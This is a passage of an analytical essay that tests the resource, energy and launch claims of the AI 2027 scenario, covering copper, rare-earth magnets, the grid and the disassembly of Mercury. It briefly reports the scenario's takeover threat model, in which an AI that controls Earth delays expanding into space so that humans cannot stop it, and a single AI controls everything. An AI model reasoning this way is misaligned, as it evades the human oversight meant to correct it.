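Many of the scenario's robots are really machine tools, which are heavier. If the average machine weighed a tonne and contained 700 kg of steel and 50 kg of copper, the zones would use about 0.5% of the world's steel and 2.6% of its copper. Neither amount would cause a shortage in the first year.

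Powering a growing economy takes far more copper than building its robots. A solar farm uses about three tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, and night and cloud mean that it takes about five megawatts of capacity to produce an average of one megawatt. Adding a terawatt of average output would therefore take 15 million tonnes of copper, or two-thirds of what mines produce in a year. The world generates an average of about 3.6 terawatts of electricity. Doubling that in four years with solar power alone would take roughly 60% of the copper mined in those years, although aluminium can replace copper in many cables.

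### Finding ore and opening mines

The US Geological Survey puts the world's copper reserves at about 980 million tonnes, enough for over 40 years at the present rate of mining. If use doubled every year, they would last about five years, and industry would by then be using some 700 million tonnes a year. The richest known field of metallic nodules on the Pacific floor contains an estimated 226 million tonnes of copper, which would last another three or four months. Seabed mining, the first remedy that *AI 2027* suggests, could help much more with nickel and cobalt.

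But reserves are only the deposits that companies could mine profitably with current methods and prices. In the mid-1990s, the same agency's figure for copper was a little over 300 million tonnes. Miners have extracted more than that since, yet reserves have tripled, because geologists found new deposits and companies learned to use poorer ore. Iron is even less likely to run short, since it makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust.

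This record supports Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who expect millions of superintelligences to find new deposits and invent better ways of extracting metal from ore. Davidson and Hadshar similarly argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, replaced scarce ones and mined better. They add that the human body shows that nature can make something like a humanoid robot from carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, which are abundant. If robots were made this way, energy, not metals, would limit their number. Such a machine is physically possible, but no engineer knows how to build one.

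The historical argument is convincing about how much metal people could eventually obtain. It is much weaker about how quickly, because copper reserves took 30 years to triple and would have to grow about as fast as the robot economy. A 2025 S&P Global analysis found that mines opened since 2020 had taken nearly 18 years on average to go from discovery to production, compared with about six years for mines opened in the 1990s. KoBold Metals, which uses AI to search for ore, invested in a large copper deposit in Zambia in 2022 and hopes to start production there in the early 2030s.

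Most of that time goes on exploration and feasibility studies, which typically take more than a decade. Planning and permits take about 1.8 years, and building the mine takes 2.6. Better prospecting could shorten the exploration, and companies already know of many undeveloped deposits. Governments could waive the permits, as they do in the zones. The construction time would be harder to remove. At today's speed, a mine started in mid-2028 would open around early 2031, after the robot economy of the race ending had filled large parts of the ocean.

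One critic of *The industrial explosion* used these lead times to argue that mining would make annual doubling impossible. One of the note's authors replied that a three-year construction time does not imply a three-year doubling time. An industry that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years, so its planners would start building eight times as many mines as it currently needs. This works but costs more. If building mines instantly would take 1% of the economy's output, starting them three years early could take up to 8%, because the economy is only an eighth as large when work begins.

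The critic also asked who would pay for the mines if AI made interest rates soar. This is the same problem in financial terms. An investor who can double their money every year by building robot factories will fund a mine that takes three years to build only if it will be worth at least eight times its cost when it opens. Copper prices would have to rise enough to make the mine that valuable. A central planner could order the mines without waiting for prices to rise, but would still have to start them three years before the need was obvious.

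Binder thinks the economy could easily bear such costs, because mining is only about 1% of output. If every tonne of ore took ten times as much effort to extract, mining would need 10% of output instead of 1%, leaving about 9% less for everything else. His argument applies to ore that becomes more expensive, but an economy can also suffer when a cheap material fails to arrive.

### Magnets and export licences

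A shortage of rare-earth magnets can stop car production, even though the magnets account for a tiny fraction of a car's price. China makes over 90% of the strongest type and refines a similar share of the metals used to make it. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week because it had run out of magnets.

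Musk said in April 2025 that the magnet shortage was affecting Tesla's Optimus robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. An American robot zone like those in *AI 2027* could not truthfully give that assurance, because the Pentagon has first claim on the zone's output and is arming against China.

China announced wider controls in October 2025, covering five more elements and some foreign products made with Chinese material. After President Trump met President Xi at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the licence requirements it had introduced in April.

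The United States is building its own supply of magnets. In July 2025, the Defense Department agreed to invest in MP Materials, which owns the country's main rare-earth mine, and to support a new magnet factory. The company expects the factory to raise its magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, starting in about 2028. At 3.5 kg per robot, that would be enough for 2.9 million robots a year if none went to cars or missiles. If American zones made half of the scenario's 12 million robots, they would need 21,000 tonnes.

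Designers could also use motors without rare-earth magnets, as some electric cars do. These motors are usually heavier for the same strength, which matters more in a robot's arm than in a car or a machine tool bolted to the floor. A superintelligence might find a better magnet, and factories could make weaker ones from iron and other common materials straight away. China's controls would therefore be more likely to delay an American robot economy by a year or two, and make some of its robots clumsier, than to stop it. The controls would not slow a Chinese robot economy.

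### Electricity in the first few years

In Binder's model of the American economy, electricity output first doubles in about four years, growing 19% a year. World electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025. China's electricity output doubled in about five years after 2002, so Binder's pace would be fast but not far outside experience.

Solar power is the obvious candidate to provide the extra electricity. Its output grew by 30% in 2025, a doubling time of 2.6 years, but it still supplied only 8.7% of the world's electricity. The year's increase was therefore equal to about 2% of all generation. Increasing total generation by 19% with solar alone would have taken more than nine times as many new panels.

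New power stations and factories also need grid connections. At the end of 2024, projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts were waiting for connections in the United States, almost twice the capacity of the country's existing power stations. Many will never be built, and completed projects have typically taken four years or more from application to operation. In mid-2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that the average wait was 128 weeks for a large transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid.

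Those waits are longer than the 20 months in which the race ending's robot economy fills the zones and parts of the sea. But a transformer takes only months to build. Customers wait years because the factories are full and manufacturers have hesitated to expand after earlier booms ended badly. A robot economy could build its own transformer factories, or avoid the grid by putting generators next to its plants, as xAI did in Memphis. It would need to order or start making the equipment before the robot factories were ready for it.

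### Oil, coal and growth without them

Fossil fuels accounted for 86% of the world's energy supply in 2025. Binder identifies oil as the one resource that would run short, and he expects the economy to exhaust the cheap reserves after growing severalfold. Nachtrieb and Smith list 6.2 trillion barrels of oil, including deposits too expensive to use today. At the present rate of consumption, that oil would last 173 years and coal would last over 3,000. If consumption doubled every year, the oil would last seven years and coal about 11.

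Supply could fail sooner for political reasons. China imported 73% of its oil in 2025, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in late February 2026 showed how exposed importers are.

Warming would become a limit before coal ran out. Energy use released 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Five doublings of energy use with the same mix of fuels would raise this to over 1,100 billion tonnes a year. By the usual estimate, each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the Earth by about 0.45 °C, so the planet would warm by about half a degree every year. If the same energy came from reactors, their waste heat would add about 0.4 °C in total.

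A government that cared about this would have to power its robot economy with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. Binder estimates that at today's costs the economy would then take closer to two years than one to double. His design for thin, short-lived panels would presumably make the slowdown much smaller, if manufacturers could build them at scale. With a doubling time of two years, the zones in *AI 2027* would not quite double in size between mid-2028 and early 2030.

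## From robot factories to industry in space

If a robot economy kept doubling on Earth, it would run short of land, sunlight or ways to get rid of heat within a decade or two. In both endings of *AI 2027*, machines go into space at about the time the zones fill up. In the race ending, trillions of tonnes of planetary material orbit the sun by 2035. This is the scenario's most extreme industrial claim, and one of the few that readers can check with simple physics.

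### Why industry would leave the Earth

The main attraction of space is energy. The sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and less than one part in two billion reaches the Earth. A solar panel in space near the Earth gets about 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre, uninterrupted by night or cloud, which is roughly seven times the average at the planet's surface. Machines in space can also radiate their waste heat without warming the Earth's climate. Materials are plentiful, since the uninhabited asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^18 tonnes.

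Countries might have a strategic reason to expand into space before industry has filled the Earth. *How to make the future better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make it permanent by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. The essay mentions a billionfold increase in energy, which is consistent with the figures above.

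According to a note in *AI 2027*, however, an AI that started expanding into space a few years late would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach, while a risky move might let humans stop it. An AI that controlled the Earth in 2030 would therefore have a strong reason to expand into space, but not much need to do it by 2035.

### Lifting a trillion tonnes

A trillion tonnes of rock would fill a cube about seven kilometres on each side. The least energy that can lift a kilogram out of a planet's gravity is *GM*/*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the planet's mass and *R* its radius. For the Earth this is about 63 megajoules, so a trillion tonnes (10^15 kg) needs

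10^15 kg × 6.3 × 10^7 J/kg = 6.3 × 10^22 joules,

or about 105 years of present world energy use. Spread over five years, it is 400 terawatts, 20 times what the world uses now. Material that only just escapes from the Earth goes into orbit round the sun, so this is the minimum for the scenario's rings of satellites if they come from the Earth. The scenario's notes name Mercury and the asteroids as alternatives.

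| Source | Megajoules per kilogram | Years of present world energy use, for a trillion tonnes | Average power over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 63 | 105 | 400 terawatts |
| Mercury | 9 | 15 | 57 terawatts |
| The Moon | 2.8 | 5 | 18 terawatts |
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.8 terawatts |

Mercury and the Moon also have almost no air, so a mass driver, a long track that accelerates cargo with electromagnets, could launch material straight off the surface. On Earth, the cargo would hit dense air at 11 kilometres a second.

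Rockets avoid that problem but waste most of their energy. SpaceX's Starship is meant to burn about 5,000 tonnes of propellant to carry roughly 100 tonnes into low orbit. That is over 500 megajoules per kilogram of cargo, and escaping Earth's gravity would take more. Launching a trillion tonnes into low orbit would take some 50 trillion tonnes of propellant, including about 11 trillion tonnes of methane, which is more than 3,000 years of the world's natural gas production.

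Whether the scenario's economy could supply the energy can be estimated if we assume that by the start of 2030 it uses as much energy as the whole world does today, that this use doubles every seven and a half months, and that half the energy goes to launches that waste none. By the start of 2035, it would have lifted slightly more than a trillion tonnes from the Earth. If its energy use doubled once a year instead, it would have lifted about 200 billion tonnes.

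So the claim is barely compatible with the scenario's summary growth figure, and only if launchers are far more efficient than rockets. The same energy would lift seven times as much mass from Mercury, but the machines would first have to travel there.

### How fast launches would have to grow

Rockets carried roughly 3,000 tonnes into orbit in 2025, most of it SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites. For the yearly mass to reach a trillion tonnes, it would have to double

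log₂(10^12 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 28 times.

Fitting these doublings into the ten years to 2035 would require one about every four months. If rapid growth began only in 2030, from 10,000 tonnes a year, launches would have to double about every ten weeks. The 2025 figure is approximate, but doubling or halving it would change the number of doublings by only one.

The mass launched into space each year has recently doubled about every two to three years. At that pace, it would reach a trillion tonnes a year between about 2080 and 2110. Even if it doubled every year, it would not get there until 2053. The scenario's date therefore depends on doubling times well below a year, or on making most of the satellites somewhere other than Earth. Engineers have studied manufacturing beyond Earth for decades, because a factory that could copy itself on the Moon or Mercury would need only one delivery.

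### NASA's self-copying lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought a team to the University of Santa Clara to study automation in space. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the team's report, includes a plan to land a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon. Using only sunlight and lunar soil, the seed would build a second factory in about a year. It would mine the soil, separate out useful elements, make parts and assemble them. According to NASA's abstract of the chapter *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), people could reprogram the factory remotely to make other products, and its copies could also copy themselves.

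A 100-tonne factory that doubled in mass every year would reach about 100,000 tonnes after ten years and nearly a trillion tonnes after 33. The team wanted NASA to start on a laboratory demonstration immediately and to have a factory working on the Moon early in the twenty-first century, but nobody has built one.

The one-year copying time was more a design goal than a result. In 1980 Robert Freitas, one of the report's editors, also designed a self-copying interstellar probe that would have taken 500 years to reproduce, mostly because it gathered its fusion fuel slowly. Copying time depends on what the machine has to make and where it gets the materials, and no one has tested either design in practice.

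The team called a factory's ability to make everything it needs "closure". Freitas and Gilbreath write that to prove closure, engineers would have to break the seed down on paper to its screws, washers and springs, and show that it could make every one. The team did not do this, but it argued that closure was plausible and expected an early factory to make 90–96% of its own mass. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

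### A smaller seed with imported chips

Three decades later, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (Metzger et al., 2013) proposed a plan that starts with incomplete closure. The first machines on the Moon would produce crude metals, ceramics and simple solar cells, while all electronics would come from Earth. Later generations would make circuit boards but import the chips, and the last generation would make the chips too. People on Earth would operate the robots remotely until the robots could work autonomously, after which the industry could spread to the asteroids.

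In their model, 12 tonnes of cargo landed over about 20 years grows into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes of cargo and faster machines, the result is as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 humanoids. The ratio of final mass to cargo implies an average doubling time of about five and a half years in the first case and two years in the second. The true doubling times would be somewhat shorter, since some of the cargo arrives late.

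These figures would appeal to a space agency, because 41 tonnes is a small amount of cargo. But the growth is far slower than anything in the race ending, and 40,000 tonnes would still have to double almost 25 more times to reach a trillion tonnes. Metzger and colleagues describe their model as simple and say it needs further analysis. Developing each generation of machines takes up much of the 20 years. A superintelligence could presumably shorten that work, but it would still have to test the machines in lunar dust and vacuum.

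### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) made the best known calculation on a planetary scale in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to know whether a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, which would require most of the sun's power. They proposed turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the sun.

Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy, and a tenth of that energy goes to launching material into space. Half the material can be made into more panels, which weigh 3.92 kg per square metre. Processing each batch and moving it into the right orbit takes five years.

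At Mercury's distance from the sun, a square metre of collector supplies about 3,000 watts. The tenth available for lifting can launch

300 W × 3.16 × 10^7 s ÷ 9 × 10^6 J/kg ≈ 1,050 kg a year,

and half of this is enough for another 134 square metres. During the five years that the first batch takes, the original panels therefore lift enough material for about 670 times their own area. That is why growth can be so fast despite the long delay. Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years.

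A trillion tonnes is about one part in 330 million of Mercury's mass, but starting from one square kilometre of collectors, the plan would take about 12 to 16 years to lift that much. Machines that landed in 2030 would therefore miss 2035 by about 7 to 11 years. To finish in five years without waiting for new collectors, they would need about 190,000 square kilometres of panels at the start. At one kilogram per square metre, those panels would weigh 190 million tonnes, over 60,000 times as much as rockets put into orbit in 2025.

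The result depends heavily on the five-year processing time, though. If superintelligence cut it to six months and nothing else changed, the same arithmetic would give a trillion tonnes in under three years. A small array that reached Mercury by 2032 would then be enough, which is the most favourable case for the scenario's date.

This arithmetic counts energy and collectors but leaves out the mass drivers, refineries and robots, which would have to multiply just as quickly. An array that collects enough energy to lift 134 times its own area in panels each year cannot grow that fast if the launchers only double once a year. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that full automation and self-copying machines will be available "over the next few millennia", not by the 2030s. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, studies machines that known physics allows but nobody can yet build,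 so it can show that a project is possible but not how soon it could happen.

### Heat and energy on Mercury

An older objection is that taking Mercury apart would require too much energy. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports a calculation by the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, with help from the astronomer Phil Plait, that the collectors would need 174 years to supply as much energy as the job used. But the job takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the sun radiates in about 80 minutes. Even with the losses that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for, a complete swarm would supply that much in about two days, so Knapp must have assumed a far smaller collecting area.

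Waste heat is a better objection. Near the end of the project, machines on Mercury would be using a large share of the sun's output. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calculates that if the sun's whole output went into the planet, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvins to radiate that energy away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvins. Disassembling the planet would take many decades instead of 31 years if the surface had to stay below that temperature, and thousands of years if it had to stay cool enough for ordinary machinery.

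The objection hardly matters for the scenario. Launching a trillion tonnes over five years at Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency would use about 570 terawatts, while Mercury already absorbs or reflects about 6,500 terawatts of sunlight. Heat becomes a serious limit only when the robots try to remove a large part of the planet. thequantummilkman suggests that they could then turn to asteroids, which are spread out and easier to cool, or make the collectors much thinner to need less material.

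On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a trillion tonnes would also make enough collectors to supply about 380,000 terawatts, more than twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI would have little need for "trillions" of tonnes for energy until it had a use for that much power.

### The parts that a seed cannot make

All these plans become much harder if the factories can't make everything. A factory that imports 4% of its mass, the best case in the NASA study, would need 40 billion tonnes of vitamin parts from Earth to grow to a trillion tonnes. Space industry could then grow only as fast as rockets could deliver those parts. Even if each tonne of satellite needed only one gram of imported chips, a trillion tonnes would need a million tonnes of chips, over 300 times the total mass that rockets launched in 2025.

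Chips are the hardest case. One of ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the whole NASA seed, and contains parts from thousands of suppliers. A seed able to make such a machine would have to include much of the supply chain behind it. Designers could use older chips, which need simpler equipment, or send control signals from computers elsewhere so that the satellites need very little electronics. Either option would lower the performance of each machine but might make the whole industry grow faster.

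The choice of site creates further gaps. Lunar soil contains plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium but very little of the carbon, nitrogen and copper that factories on Earth use for plastics, lubricants and wiring. Aluminium can replace copper, and the Moon's poles have some ice, but each substitution means redesigning and testing a machine. On Mercury, where the daytime surface reaches about 430 °C, tests would also start late because of the long journey. The European and Japanese spacecraft BepiColombo left in October 2018 and is due to enter orbit there in November 2026. A direct flight takes only three or four months but uses much more fuel.

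Biology or molecular manufacturing might solve the problem with a machine that builds itself from a few common elements. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram self-copying device for their intergalactic probes, pointing out that a one-gram acorn can produce an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of the copying part of Freitas's probe. The range is so wide that nobody can yet say how much a seed would weigh, let alone how long superintelligence would take to design one.

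Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that writers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how difficult a Dyson swarm is to build. It proposes choosing a specific technology and estimating how long a given number of AI workers with given abilities would take to build it. Epoch AI knew of only one public example, Binder's work on solar power. As evidence that such exercises can work, the paper cites the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's case also suggests that correctly calculating that a technology is possible does little to predict when it will be built.

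### Space industry in 2026

The space industry launches things from Earth and makes almost nothing elsewhere. SpaceX charges about $74 million for a Falcon 9 launch, or a little over $4,000 a kilogram for a customer who fills the rocket. The much larger Starship is supposed to lower the price by being fully reusable. It had made 11 test flights by the end of 2025, and none had put a working satellite into orbit.

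AI companies are interested in space mainly as a place for data centres, because sunlight there is almost constant and there is no local opposition. China put 12 computing satellites into orbit in May 2025, and the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip that November. Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027. Its researchers estimate that launch prices could fall to about $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, when launching a data centre might cost about as much as powering one on the ground.

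SpaceX has the largest plans. In January 2026 it asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and in February it merged with Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk then wrote about launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, and later building them on the Moon and launching them from there with a mass driver. A million tonnes a year would be more than 300 times the present rate, but at that pace it would take a million years to launch a trillion tonnes.

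Manufacturing in space is at a much earlier stage. The American company Varda has made drug crystals in orbit and brought them back, and astronauts have printed small metal parts on the International Space Station, but both used materials from Earth. Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil in a laboratory on Earth. The clearest success with local materials is MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover, which produced a total of 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian air between 2021 and 2023.

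These efforts show that several of the steps work on a small scale. No company or space agency has yet mined ore on another world, refined it and made a machine part from it. A seed factory would have to do this for thousands of different parts without human repair crews.

### Plan A's later start

In the race ending, factories spread into space within about three years of superintelligence. In Plan A, superintelligence comes only after years of growth in the monitored zones, and it then helps governments decide what to do with the rest of the universe. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander contrasts this with an uncontrolled future of "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033". He says the team chose 2040 for narrative flow, and that people should give the AIs until 2100 if they need that long to be sure superintelligence is safe. The plan therefore has no firm date for industry in space.

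The team put most of the details in an Epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement, rather than the main text, because it worried that auctions of galaxies would put off officials in Washington. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post, the Epilogue turns the distribution of wealth before AGI into permanent property rights over cosmic resources, and some people buy up other people's galaxies. The critic objects to a permanent underclass, even one that would be rich by 2026 standards.

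Such rights would also need enforcing across enormous distances. The supplement suggests in passing that governments could attach a requirement to every colonising probe. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* develops this into a proposal to put superintelligent surveillance on each one. Without it, Forethought argues, a settler could cheat a trading partner for millions of years before anyone else heard about it, and nobody could collect taxes for shared projects such as defence. Such rules would matter little in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where a single AI controls everything.

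Plan A's industry would be better prepared when it began expanding into space. If world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, energy use might reach 700 to 4,000 terawatts, depending on how closely it follows output. Lifting a trillion tonnes from the Earth over five years would then take between a tenth and just over half of the world's energy, if the launchers wasted none. If space industry came as long after superintelligence as it does in the race ending, the trillion tonnes would be in orbit in the late 2040s, about 12 years later than in *AI 2027*. A delay of that length would lose almost none of the reachable resources, by the scenario's reasoning about the tiny sliver.
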